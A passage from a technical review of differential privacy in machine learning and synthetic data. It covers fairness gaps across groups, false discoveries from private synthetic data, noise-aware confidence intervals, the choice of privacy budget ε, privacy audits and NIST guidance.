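| Adult | 23.9% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Bank churn | 20.3% | 19.7% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Bank marketing | 11.6% | 10.8% | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
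| Card default | 22.1% | 19.8% | 1.4% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| German credit | 30.0% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

DP-CTGAN produced roughly the right number of rare cases, but noise still lowered balanced accuracy by 4 to 13 points. DP-TVAE almost stopped producing the rare class on five tables. The rare class shrank further on every table at ε = 10, which requires less noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Clipping may be responsible, since it applies at both budgets.

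Common remedies for imbalance work less well under DP. Ordinary CTGAN trains more often on rows with rare values, and it raised the rare class's share in Give Me Some Credit from 6.7% to 33%. Zuo and colleagues removed this feature from the private version because unequal sampling complicates the privacy calculation.

Discarding rows from the common class until the two classes were equal raised the balanced accuracy of ordinary TVAE by 5 to 10 points on all six tables, but lowered that of DP-CTGAN at ε = 1 by 1 to 3 points on each. Balancing cut the training rows in Give Me Some Credit from about 120,000 to 16,000, and noise does more damage to a smaller dataset. These results come from single runs, so the small drops on individual tables may be due to chance. The privacy guarantee may also be weaker than stated, because adding one rare record means keeping one more common record, so one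 person can change two rows.

The benchmark did not include AIM or other methods based on marginals, which generally do better on tables.

### Gaps without privacy noise

Some of the inequality in synthetic data has little to do with privacy. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten white people for every Black person. The table shows the average total variation distance (TVD) error on two-way marginals within each group.

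| Method | ε | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model | 1 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| AIM, one model | 10 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| AIM, one model | No privacy | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.112 |
| AIM, a model per group | 1 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| AIM, a model per group | 10 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| AIM, a model per group | No privacy | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

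With one model for everyone, the error for Black people was about three times as large at ε = 1 and still more than three times as large without noise. AIM selects relationships that reduce the total error, which the larger groups dominate. The non-private version is an imperfect baseline because it is a special adaptation of AIM that did worse than the private one. MST provides a cleaner comparison because its errors hardly changed with ε. Its error for Black men was 0.163 at ε = 1 and 0.160 without privacy.

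Fitting a separate model to each group almost halved the error for Black people at ε = 10. Since each person belongs to one group, every model can use nearly the full ε. But at ε = 1, fidelity barely improved, and classifiers trained on the synthetic data got worse. Their AUC loss relative to classifiers trained on real data rose from 1.9 to 2.7 points for Black women and from 1.2 to 1.4 for white men. Each separate model has to learn the patterns that all groups share from fewer records, which is harder when ε is small.

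Noise can also create a gap between groups where there was none. In a test on artificial data with two equally large groups, AIM produced better results for the group with simpler relationships at ε = 1, but not when run without privacy. The noise probably caused AIM to miss relationships that mattered only in the more complex group.

### Tuning and changes to clipping

In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that DP-SGD need not widen gaps between groups if developers tune its settings for private training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), using four tabular and two image datasets at ε = 5. With settings reused from non-private training, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets. Tuning for private training raised overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed the gap on only three and brought it to the non-private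 level on only one.

The choice of metric may explain part of the disagreement. De Oliveira and colleagues compared AUCs. On the Adult dataset, Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD with borrowed settings widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. Their tuning was also limited, with batches of at most 512, while the best private image classifiers use thousands of images per batch.

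A more direct remedy is to change the clipping. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) proposed a separate clipping limit for each group, which requires group labels during training. A later method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, doesn't need these labels. It scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. After tuning, it narrowed the accuracy gap more than ordinary DP-SGD on only two of the six datasets, though it rarely made the gap worse.

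Giving rare examples extra weight increases how much each person can influence the model, so training requires more noise. Remedies for classifiers trained on private synthetic tables have had little testing. *Where to Intervene?*, published in July 2026, describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of them.

### Pretraining and medical images

The strongest evidence that private models can avoid widening performance gaps between groups comes from Berrada and colleagues' pretrained X-ray classifier. They divided the patients in MIMIC-CXR by age, sex, race and combinations of these, and compared each group's AUC with the overall AUC. Averaged over 20 runs, the gaps at ε = 8 were about the same as without privacy. The difference between the private and non-private gaps varied more for small groups but averaged close to zero at every group size. They report the same result for smaller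 values of ε and for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, but warn that it may hold only for groups above a minimum size.

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and list only five that compare patient groups. One of the five, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, found that chest X-ray models disadvantaged older patients with and without privacy, and that stricter budgets hardly changed this. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, but the models worked better for them than for others, and this advantage grew as privacy became stricter. Their X-rays may be easier to read because younger patients cooperate more easily during imaging. On abdominal CT scans, older patients were disadvantaged only at very strict budgets. In a study of speech disorders, private training disproportionately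 harmed some age groups.

Some of these studies measure fairness by comparing how often the model predicts disease in each group. Many diseases are more common in older people, so a difference in predictions doesn't necessarily mean the model is less accurate for them.

### Lost accuracy or privacy noise?

For large groups, most of the extra gap seems to come from the loss of overall accuracy. At ε = 8, the X-ray classifier had an overall AUC within 2 points of the non-private one's, and its gaps were no larger. In the tuning experiments, settings with higher overall accuracy also had smaller gaps on several datasets. Anything that helps a private model learn the task, such as pretraining or larger batches, should therefore help most groups that have enough records.

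A model with high overall accuracy can still do badly on a very small group. If 8s make up a tenth of the test images, a 20-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points. When a group has very few records, noise and clipping can keep the model from learning what is specific to it, even if the model has learned everything else. A small gap between groups isn't always a good sign. Demelius and colleagues cite earlier work in which stricter privacy made results more equal because the model's predictions became more random for everyone.

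Losses in small groups are also hard to detect. If a model is right for 80% of a group and the test set includes 50 people from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 5-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

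## Can statistical findings from private synthetic data be trusted?

Many published findings still hold when researchers replace the real data with private synthetic data. But ordinary confidence intervals and p-values from synthetic data are unreliable under a strict privacy budget, and a test may detect a difference that comes only from the noise added for privacy. Some methods account for this noise and give valid intervals, though these can be too wide to be useful.

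### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual formulas allow only for sampling error. Software applies these formulas to synthetic rows as if they were an ordinary sample, which ignores the noise added for privacy and makes the interval too narrow.

Suppose a hospital compares two groups of n = 500 patients, and the true complication rate is p = 20% in both. It publishes the number of complications in each group as part of a release of ten counts at ε = 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 15 on each count. A synthesizer then produces 500 rows per group that match the noisy counts. The variance of the difference between the two synthetic rates is

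2p(1 − p)/n + 2σ²/n²

The first term is sampling error and the second is privacy noise. Together they give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, but an ordinary test uses only the first term and gets 2.5. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would find a difference 32% of the time when there is none.

| Patients per group | ε | Standard error in the test (points) | Actual standard error (points) | False positives |
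|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 72% |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 32% |

Generating extra rows makes this worse. If the hospital expanded each group of 500 to 5,000 synthetic rows, the test would use a standard error of 0.8 points although the actual one would still be 4.9, and three in four tests would give a false positive.

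Many synthesizers also draw their rows at random from a fitted model instead of matching the counts exactly. With as many synthetic rows as real ones, this doubles the sampling variance and raises the false-positive rate to 17%, even without privacy noise.

### False discoveries

In *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024), Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues measured false positives. They drew two groups from the same normal distribution, made private synthetic versions and applied the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups by the ranks of their values. They ran each setting 1,000 times. For most generators, the original data had between 50 and 20,000 people and ε ranged from 0.01 to 10.

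| Generator | When were false positives close to 5%? |
|---|---|
| Perturbed histogram (Laplace noise on each count) | At ε = 5 and above, or at ε = 1 with 20,000 people |
| Private-PGM | At ε = 5 and above, or at ε = 1 with 20,000 people |
| MWEM (repeatedly corrects the statistics that fit worst) | Never, even at ε = 10 |
| Private GAN | Never, and the rate rose with ε |
| Smoothed histogram | Always, but it hid most real differences below ε = 5 |

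In one example with 500 people, the original data gave a p-value of 0.90, which showed no sign of a difference. Synthetic data from the perturbed histogram at ε = 0.1 gave a p-value of 0.00002. Noise alone can't explain the GAN's errors, because raising its ε meant training it longer with the same noise per step.

The smoothed histogram avoids false positives by adding the same number of imaginary records, 2m/ε, to every bin before drawing m synthetic rows. To draw 500 rows at ε = 1, it adds 1,000 records per bin. With two groups and 100 bins each, it adds 200,000 imaginary records to 20,000 real ones. Equal additions create no false difference, but they shrink any real difference between the groups.

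Montoya Perez and colleagues chose 100 bins as an extreme case. They also simulated prostate cancer patients with six variables and more realistic bins, and added t-tests, chi-squared tests and median tests. False positives were again common except with large datasets and loose privacy budgets. When a real difference existed, tests at ε below 10 were often more likely to detect one in the synthetic data than in the original data, but this was mostly because the synthesizer had created false differences.

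A data owner who knows the question in advance can avoid the problem by running a private version of the test on the real data. The private Mann–Whitney test kept false positives near 5% at every privacy budget and sample size tested. In real data from 500 prostate patients, it also detected the difference in a blood marker between high-risk and other patients at ε = 1 and above.

### Replicating published findings

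Reproducing findings that have already held up in real data is an easier test for synthetic data. In *Epistemic Parity* (2022), Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues re-ran 106 findings from eight peer-reviewed social-science papers. They turned each finding into a yes/no condition, such as whether one group's rate was higher than another's. They fitted six synthesizers ten times each at six privacy budgets, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 7.4. They drew 25 datasets from each fit and counted how often each condition held. As a control, they randomly reweighted the real data, and over 97% of the findings held every time.

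| Subject of the paper | People | Columns | Findings reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher support and maths scores | 14,575 | 9 | All, with all six synthesizers |
| Mentors and college education | 4,173 | 11 | All, with all six |
| Family support and emotions | 1,585 | 17 | All, with five; PrivMRF was too slow |
| Racial bias in predicted maths scores | 15,054 | 57 | All, with GEM and a private GAN; the rest were too slow |
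| Interest in science careers | 20,242 | 9 | Nearly all; every method struggled with one |
| Obesity and cerebrovascular death | 3,361 | 16 | Nearly all; every method struggled with one |
| Marijuana as a first drug | 293,581 | 6 | A reasonable share only with PrivBayes and MST |
| School football and later depression | 1,762 | 27 | A convincing share only with GEM |

The budget made little difference. Easy findings mostly held even at ε = 0.05, and hard ones still failed at ε = 7.4.

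Three findings were hard for every synthesizer to reproduce at every privacy budget, and all three depended on specific figures. One was an average of 12.53 years of schooling, another gave the percentages of people with five disorders, and the third compared how many students from richer and poorer families kept or developed an interest in science careers. Rosenblatt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the noise in columns with many possible values.

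The researchers attribute the failures on the marijuana paper to its large sample, but noise should matter less in a larger table. The failures more likely occur because the paper compares small ethnic groups, whose counts are more sensitive to noise.

The test was also lenient. A comparison counted as reproduced if the two quantities stayed in the same order, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference, so a random ordering would pass half the time. The finding that obesity was not associated with cerebrovascular death counted as reproduced if the correlation was below 0.05, so a synthesizer that erased every relationship in the data would pass. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not look for false discoveries, so their results are compatible with the high false-positive rates that Montoya Perez and colleagues found.

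### Students' sleep and stress

A University of Vermont study shows that findings can change a lot in synthetic data even when the overall results look good. For *Aim high, stay private*, Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues (2026) made synthetic versions of data from about 600 first-year students who wore sleep-tracking rings and answered weekly surveys. They tested three synthesizers at ε from 1 to 100, chose AIM and recommended ε = 5 as a practical balance between privacy and accuracy.

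They checked two analyses. The first predicted stress from the 108-column survey data and was scored by R², the share of the variation in stress that the model explains. The second was a regression from an earlier paper, based on 19 columns of mostly ring data. It estimated how stress changed from week to week and how it changed when students slept more than their own average. The table gives means over the synthetic datasets, with standard deviations for the sleep effect.

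| Data | R² for stress | Weekly change in stress | Effect of extra sleep on stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.71 | −0.33 | −0.89 |
| ε = 1 | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.01 ± 0.23 |
| ε = 5 | 0.64 | −0.15 | −0.33 ± 0.25 |
| ε = 10 | 0.68 | −0.10 | −0.56 ± 0.29 |
| ε = 100 | 0.72 | −0.33 | −0.60 ± 0.17 |

At ε = 5, stress predictions were almost as good as with real data, and the synthetic data kept the broad pattern of correlations. But the sleep effect fell to little more than a third of its real size, and it varied so much between synthetic datasets that a researcher with only one might see almost no effect. At ε = 1, the sleep effect disappeared. Even at ε = 100 it was a third too small, so noise can't be the only cause. AIM treats each weekly entry as a separate record, which probably makes it hard to preserve changes within one student over time.

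For a student with ten entries, the privacy guarantee weakens from ε = 5 to ε = 50. Ghasemizade and colleagues chose the privacy budget by comparing synthetic data with the real data, which they acknowledge can also leak information.

### Accounting for the noise

An analyst can get valid confidence intervals if the data holder releases several synthetic datasets that reflect how uncertain the noisy measurements are. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Kaski and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this, NAPSU-MQ.

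1. The data holder measures a set of marginals once, with Gaussian noise.
2. A Bayesian model that includes the known size of the noise estimates which distributions could plausibly have produced the measurements.
3. The data holder picks one of these distributions at random and generates a synthetic dataset from it, then repeats this m times.
4. The analyst runs the same analysis on every dataset and records each estimate and its ordinary variance.
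5. The analyst averages the estimates and combines the variances using Rubin's rules, a set of formulas first developed for missing data.

The combined variance is

T = (1 + 1/m) · b − v̄

where b is the variance of the estimates across the datasets and v̄ is the average of their ordinary variances. The formula subtracts v̄ because part of b comes only from drawing each dataset's rows at random.

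In the hospital example with 500 patients per group at ε = 1, v̄ is about 6.4 and b is about 30.8, both in squared percentage points. With 100 datasets, T is 24.7, which gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, close to the actual 4.9. The 95% interval widens from about ±5 points to ±10.

The extra datasets use no more of the privacy budget because everything after step 1 is post-processing. Drawing many datasets from a single best-fitting model would not work, because they would all share the same error from the noise.

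Räisä and colleagues first tested NAPSU-MQ on artificial tables with 2,000 rows and three yes/no columns. Ordinary confidence intervals from four existing synthesizers were too narrow even at ε = 100, while those from NAPSU-MQ contained the true value about as often as they should. On Adult, with 46,043 rows and ten columns, NAPSU-MQ's intervals at ε = 1 were not much wider than those from the real data. Its main drawback was computing time, as it took up to ten hours, compared with 15 seconds for Private-PGM.

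NAPSU-MQ works only with categories or binned numbers, and the marginals must capture the relationships the analyst wants to study. Rare groups can also cause problems. Some of the synthetic Adult datasets had no high earners of a particular race, and a single such dataset could make the combined interval extremely wide. Räisä and colleagues fixed this by slightly penalising large coefficients in the analysis.

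According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), exact calculations are difficult because they must account for every confidential dataset that could have produced the release. NAPSU-MQ avoids this with a normal approximation. For a single type of analysis, a direct correction may be enough. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) derives such a correction for the coefficients of a private regression, with intervals that are valid in large samples.

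Valid intervals can be much wider for harder questions and smaller datasets. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) estimates the average effect of a treatment in four datasets where the true effect is known. Its noise-aware method measures statistics chosen for this purpose, such as average outcomes among treated and untreated people with similar characteristics. The table compares this method with an ordinary analysis of data from MST at ε = 1. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect, and error is root-mean-square error.

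| Dataset and outcome | Records | Error, real data | Error, MST | Coverage, MST | Error, noise-aware | Coverage, noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant programme, test score | 747 | 0.26 | 20.1 | 1.4% | 15.1 | 99.8% |
| Twins, death within a year | 11,400 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 35.2% | 0.219 | 100% |
| Simulated treatment and outcome | 4,802 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 23.6% | 8.0 | 100% |
| Job training, yearly earnings ($) | 445 | 48 | 3,290 | 11.8% | 6,163 | 100% |

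At ε = 1 and below, the noise-aware intervals were 34 to 300 times as wide as the ordinary ones. Their coverage was near 100%, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be. In the twins data, the noise-aware estimate of the effect on mortality was typically off by 22 percentage points, and a doctor could learn almost nothing from an interval wide enough to allow for that. MST's estimates were more accurate on three of the four datasets, but its intervals rarely contained the true effect.

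Noise explains only part of MST's low coverage. Asiaee and Aryan generated ten times as many synthetic rows as real rows, which makes ordinary confidence intervals about a third as wide. Even with a perfect generator and no noise, only about 45% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

Standard fidelity scores were not a dependable way to tell which results to trust. General-purpose synthesizers such as MST and AIM reproduced marginals better than the noise-aware method in nearly every setting, but better marginals did not reliably lead to more accurate effect estimates or valid intervals.

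## How strict does the budget need to be?

How strict the budget needs to be depends on which attackers the guarantee has to stop. At ε = 8, a very well-informed attacker could still learn a lot about one person, but the attacks researchers have carried out on finished models usually reveal much less. With Gaussian noise, an ε of about 1.5 keeps any attacker's gain below 15 percentage points. A budget slightly above 1 can therefore be strict enough, but a budget near 8 is hard to justify by the guarantee alone.

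### Does ε = 8 protect anyone?

Modi and colleagues call the worst-case implications of ε = 8 "dubious", because one record can make an output almost 3,000 times as likely. Yet machine learning researchers often accept any ε below 10, according to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). By the standard conversion, ε = 10 would let an attacker infer a hidden attribute with over 99% accuracy. Taken at face value, that figure means such a model offers little privacy.

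The argument against a strict budget is that differential privacy is defined for a worst case that rarely occurs, in which an attacker knows every other record and, for DP-SGD, sees every intermediate version of the model. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a 2026 interview published by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, two researchers who worked on the Kulynych paper say that even an ε of 100 often limits practical attacks well.

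Earlier evidence was less encouraging. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) cites experiments by Jayaraman and Evans in which models were useless under strong privacy settings, while the settings that preserved most of the accuracy gave little effective privacy. Pretraining has since made strong privacy possible with an acceptable loss of accuracy on some tasks, such as CIFAR-10, but the loss is still too large for most models trained from scratch.

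Part of the disagreement over how strict the budget needs to be is mathematical, because ε overstates what even the best possible attacker could learn. The rest is about how close real attackers come to the best possible one.

### The trade-off curve

An attacker who tests whether a record is in the data can raise a false alarm or miss a record that is there. The trade-off curve f(α) gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate α. It equals 1 − α under perfect privacy, when the attacker can do no better than guess, and zero everywhere when there is no privacy.

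A single pair of ε and δ gives only a rough lower limit on this curve. For one count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the exact curve is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit from ε and δ touches this curve at some points and lies well below it elsewhere, so it allows for attacks that can't exist. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies these ideas to the 2020 census, also favours a curve over a single pair, because people often misinterpret δ. It warns that the curve is difficult to compute except in special cases, but current privacy accountants can do it for DP-SGD.

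Kulynych and colleagues proved that the same curve limits several other attacks. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and wants to single out the last person, infer an attribute or reconstruct the whole record. If the attacker would succeed with probability b without the release, the probability with it is at most

1 − f(b)

The table applies this rule to a single release with Gaussian noise at δ = 10^-5. The noise has a standard deviation of 3.7 at ε = 1 and 0.6 at ε = 8.

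| Chance of success without the release | ε = 1, limit from ε and δ | ε = 1, limit from the curve | ε = 8, limit from ε and δ | ε = 8, limit from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 16% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 30% | 2.0% |

The curve implies a much lower privacy risk at ε = 8 than the standard formula does, but the risk is still high. An attacker with a 1% chance of guessing someone's diagnosis could raise it to 25%. At ε = 1, the attacker could raise it only to 2%.

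The largest gain over all starting probabilities summarises the risk in one number. Calculated from the curve, this gain is 11 percentage points at ε = 1 and 60 at ε = 8. The formula based on ε alone gives 46 and 99.9 percentage points.

### Choosing the noise from the risk

A data holder can decide how much an attack may gain, then use the curve to find the least noise that enforces that limit. For a maximum gain of 15 points, a single release needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.5 at δ = 10^-5. Someone who relied on the standard formula would choose ε = 0.3 and add more than four times as much noise.

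The reduction in noise is smaller when the comparison is with a better conversion. Kulynych and colleagues' method needed about 20% less noise for the same risk than one based on Rényi DP, a more detailed way of tracking privacy loss. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, capping the attacker's gain at 15 points, accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

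That increase is probably unusually large. An accuracy of 52% on a two-class task is close to guessing, so the noisier model had learned almost nothing, and a modest reduction in noise was enough for training to start working. A model that already works well would probably gain less.

The method changes the ε that a data holder needs for a given level of protection. It doesn't improve accuracy at a fixed ε, since the noise needed stays the same, so the losses that other researchers measured at ε = 1 still apply.

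Kulynych and colleagues warn that a risk limit can be abused, because an organisation could make a release look safe by assuming an attacker who starts out knowing very little. One of their examples shows how much this assumption matters. For the state-level data from the 2020 census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10, the maximum gain is over 99 points by the standard formula, 73 by Rényi DP and 52 by the curve. But they put the gain below 0.001 points for an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

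The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the paper measures gains on a yes/no attribute from the accuracy of the best blind guess. Answering "no" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attacker who read the raw data could gain at most 0.01 percentage points. If the attacker instead wants to guess something harder, such as a full set of answers with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right, that chance could rise to about 1% on the same curve.

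### How close do attacks come to the limit?

A privacy audit tests a training method by attacking it. A typical audit of DP-SGD works as follows.

1. Create a "canary", an unusual record that a model is likely to memorise, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
3. Guess which models saw the canary, usually by checking whether their loss on it is low.
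4. Estimate the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β, with a margin for chance.
5. Calculate the smallest ε that is consistent with these error rates:

ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α)

If the attack detects the canary in half the models trained on it and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, the true ε must be at least about 3.9. A low bound is much weaker evidence, because a better attack might have produced a higher one.

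According to Modi and colleagues, earlier audits that gave the attacker strong powers found values within about 30% of the proven ε. In the first, the attacker could choose the canary's gradient at every step, which an outsider usually can't do. Later audits got similar results when the attacker saw only the final model, and one of them used an ordinary planted image as the canary. So a data holder can't assume that the true ε of DP-SGD is much smaller than the proven one.

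Attacks were much less successful in Modi and colleagues' own tests. They trained image classifiers from scratch at ε = 10, planted a single image and let the attacker see only the final model. They also tested a filter that removes suspicious training examples. The table shows the ε each audit found.

| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
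| Wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Even without the filter, the strongest attack found only about a third of the proven ε. Each audit used only 200 models with the canary and 200 without, which could explain part of the shortfall. With so few models, even an attack that never made a mistake could prove only that ε is at least about 4.2 at the usual confidence level. Modi and colleagues therefore also assumed that the error rates follow a Gaussian curve, which can give higher estimates but means the results aren't strict lower bounds.

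The filter regularly drops the training examples with the largest gradients in each class. Over a full run, it removed 8% to 10% of the images. It doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, because the size of each gradient depends only on the example and the current private model. Two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after filtering. The filter usually lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, although accuracy on a table of shopping records at ε = 10 fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

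A filtered model may still leak information when its audited ε is zero. Audits plant unusual records, which are the kind the filter removes, so the filter may lower the audited ε without protecting people whose data look more ordinary. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the true privacy loss is smaller than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of it.

Data holders can make some strong attacks impossible by computing the gradients themselves and never publishing intermediate models, which is a good reason to worry less about the worst case. But nobody can recall a published model or dataset, and an attack that fails today may work after someone improves it.

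The attacks also suggest that the same ε can mean different levels of risk for different models. Private diffusion models are more vulnerable to membership inference than private GANs. Sebag and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion models' training loss, which gives large weights to images with very little added noise, so small changes in the parameters change the loss a lot.

### Very loose budgets and defences without guarantees

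A developer who finds that ε = 1 lowers accuracy too much may choose a defence with no formal guarantee. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared five such defences with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. The defences included hiding the model's confidence, limiting how well it fits the training data, and training a second model only on synthetic images.

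Earlier tests averaged over all the records, which made these defences look better than they were. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a "defence" that reveals whether one person is in the data and protects everyone else perfectly. It looks safer on average as the dataset grows, even though it gives that person no privacy.

Real models have the same problem to a lesser degree. With ordinary training and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a standard attack identified 4% of the training images overall. Over 20,000 training runs, it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

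Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 canaries that resembled the most exposed records and adapted the attack to each defence. The model trained only on synthetic images had looked like one of the safest in the average test, but the adapted attack identified 72% of its canaries at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

For comparison, they tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy and ignored the formal guarantee. One version was at least 88% accurate with ε above 3,000, and the other was 91% accurate with ε above 10^8. Budgets this large give no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet both versions leaked far less than the five defences. Defences about as accurate as the 91% version leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Even the safest of the five leaked ten times as much as the 88% version and was slightly less accurate.

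Clipping and noise can therefore stop known attacks even when ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. This makes DP-SGD with a loose budget a better choice than these alternatives, but it doesn't show that ε = 3,000 is safe. The experiment covered one dataset and attacks on the final model, and the protection failed when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%. A model may have to memorise some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly, in which case no defence could reach the highest accuracy and keep those examples private.

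### Synthetic data without differential privacy

Some vendors present synthetic data as anonymous because no synthetic row belongs to a real person. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) tested this claim on the Adult census table and on hospital records from Texas. An attacker saw only a synthetic table of 1,000 rows and had to decide whether a particular person's record was among the 1,000 real records used to generate it. To learn what to look for, the attacker built synthetic tables from similar data, with and without that person's record.

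The researchers measured protection on a scale from 0, where the synthetic table reveals a person's presence as clearly as the real one, to 1, where it reveals nothing. Randomly chosen people scored close to 1 with all three non-private generators, but people with rare or extreme values often did not. One hospital patient scored below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the attacker could almost always tell whether that patient was in the data. Even a generator that sampled each column separately left one person in the Adult dataset with a score below 0.32.

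A data holder would have trouble predicting who is at risk, because who was exposed depended on the generator and the statistics the attacker examined. Checking how closely synthetic rows resemble real ones doesn't solve the problem. Du and Li point out that many developers use such similarity scores as their main privacy test, and attackers have used the same scores to recover a large share of the outliers in real data.

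The most faithful synthetic data can also carry the greatest privacy risk. In Du and Li's comparison, TabDDPM was the best synthesizer without DP but carried a significant risk of membership inference. Comparing a private synthesizer with a non-private one therefore overstates the accuracy lost to privacy if the data holder could never have safely released the non-private synthesizer's output.

A strict ε doesn't guarantee privacy if the software implements it incorrectly. Stadler and colleagues tested published versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, where everyone should have had a privacy score of at least 0.89. Two of the five unusual hospital patients they targeted scored below 0.1. The programs had read each column's range and categories directly from the private data, which leaked information that ε didn't account for. After the researchers supplied the ranges and categories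 separately, most of the scores met the guarantee. They took the ranges for the hospital data from another year's records, which many data holders won't have.

### Official guidance and budgets in use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave informal advice on ε in *Differential Privacy*, a blog post that came before NIST's formal guidelines. In it, Joseph Near and David Darais describe three ranges of ε.

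| ε | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Conservative, with strong protection |
| 5 to 20 | Robust protection in a variety of settings |
| Above 20 | Possibly meaningful in some contexts, but more experience needed |

These ranges are looser than the value of about 1 that Near and Darais say researchers have recommended. They are based partly on the fact that nobody had reported a successful attack on the deployed systems discussed. That is weak evidence for any particular ε, because a successful attacker might not announce the attack and few people may have tried. According to the trade-off curve, the middle range also includes budgets that would let a well-informed attacker learn a great deal.

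NIST published its formal guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. NIST says it should help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. Near and Darais (2023) call their draft version a first step towards standards and leave parameter settings to a future standard. They warn that two guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if their units of privacy or values of δ differ. They also note that DP doesn't protect raw data stolen from the server.

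Budgets in use are often loose. For the 2020 census, *Formally Private Case Studies* gives ε = 17.14 at δ = 10^-10 for the file on persons. Aerni and colleagues mention that some systems have guarantees as weak as ε = 50. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is much lower than the census figure, but it covers only one training sequence. One record in the census persons file holds nearly everything a person contributed to it, because the census tries to count everybody exactly once.

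Apple and Google have used a unit between these two. According to Near and Darais's blog post, their systems protect all the reports one person sends in a day together. This is stronger than protecting each report separately, but the privacy loss still adds up from day to day, so the guarantee may be too weak to hide a habit such as visiting the same clinic every week.
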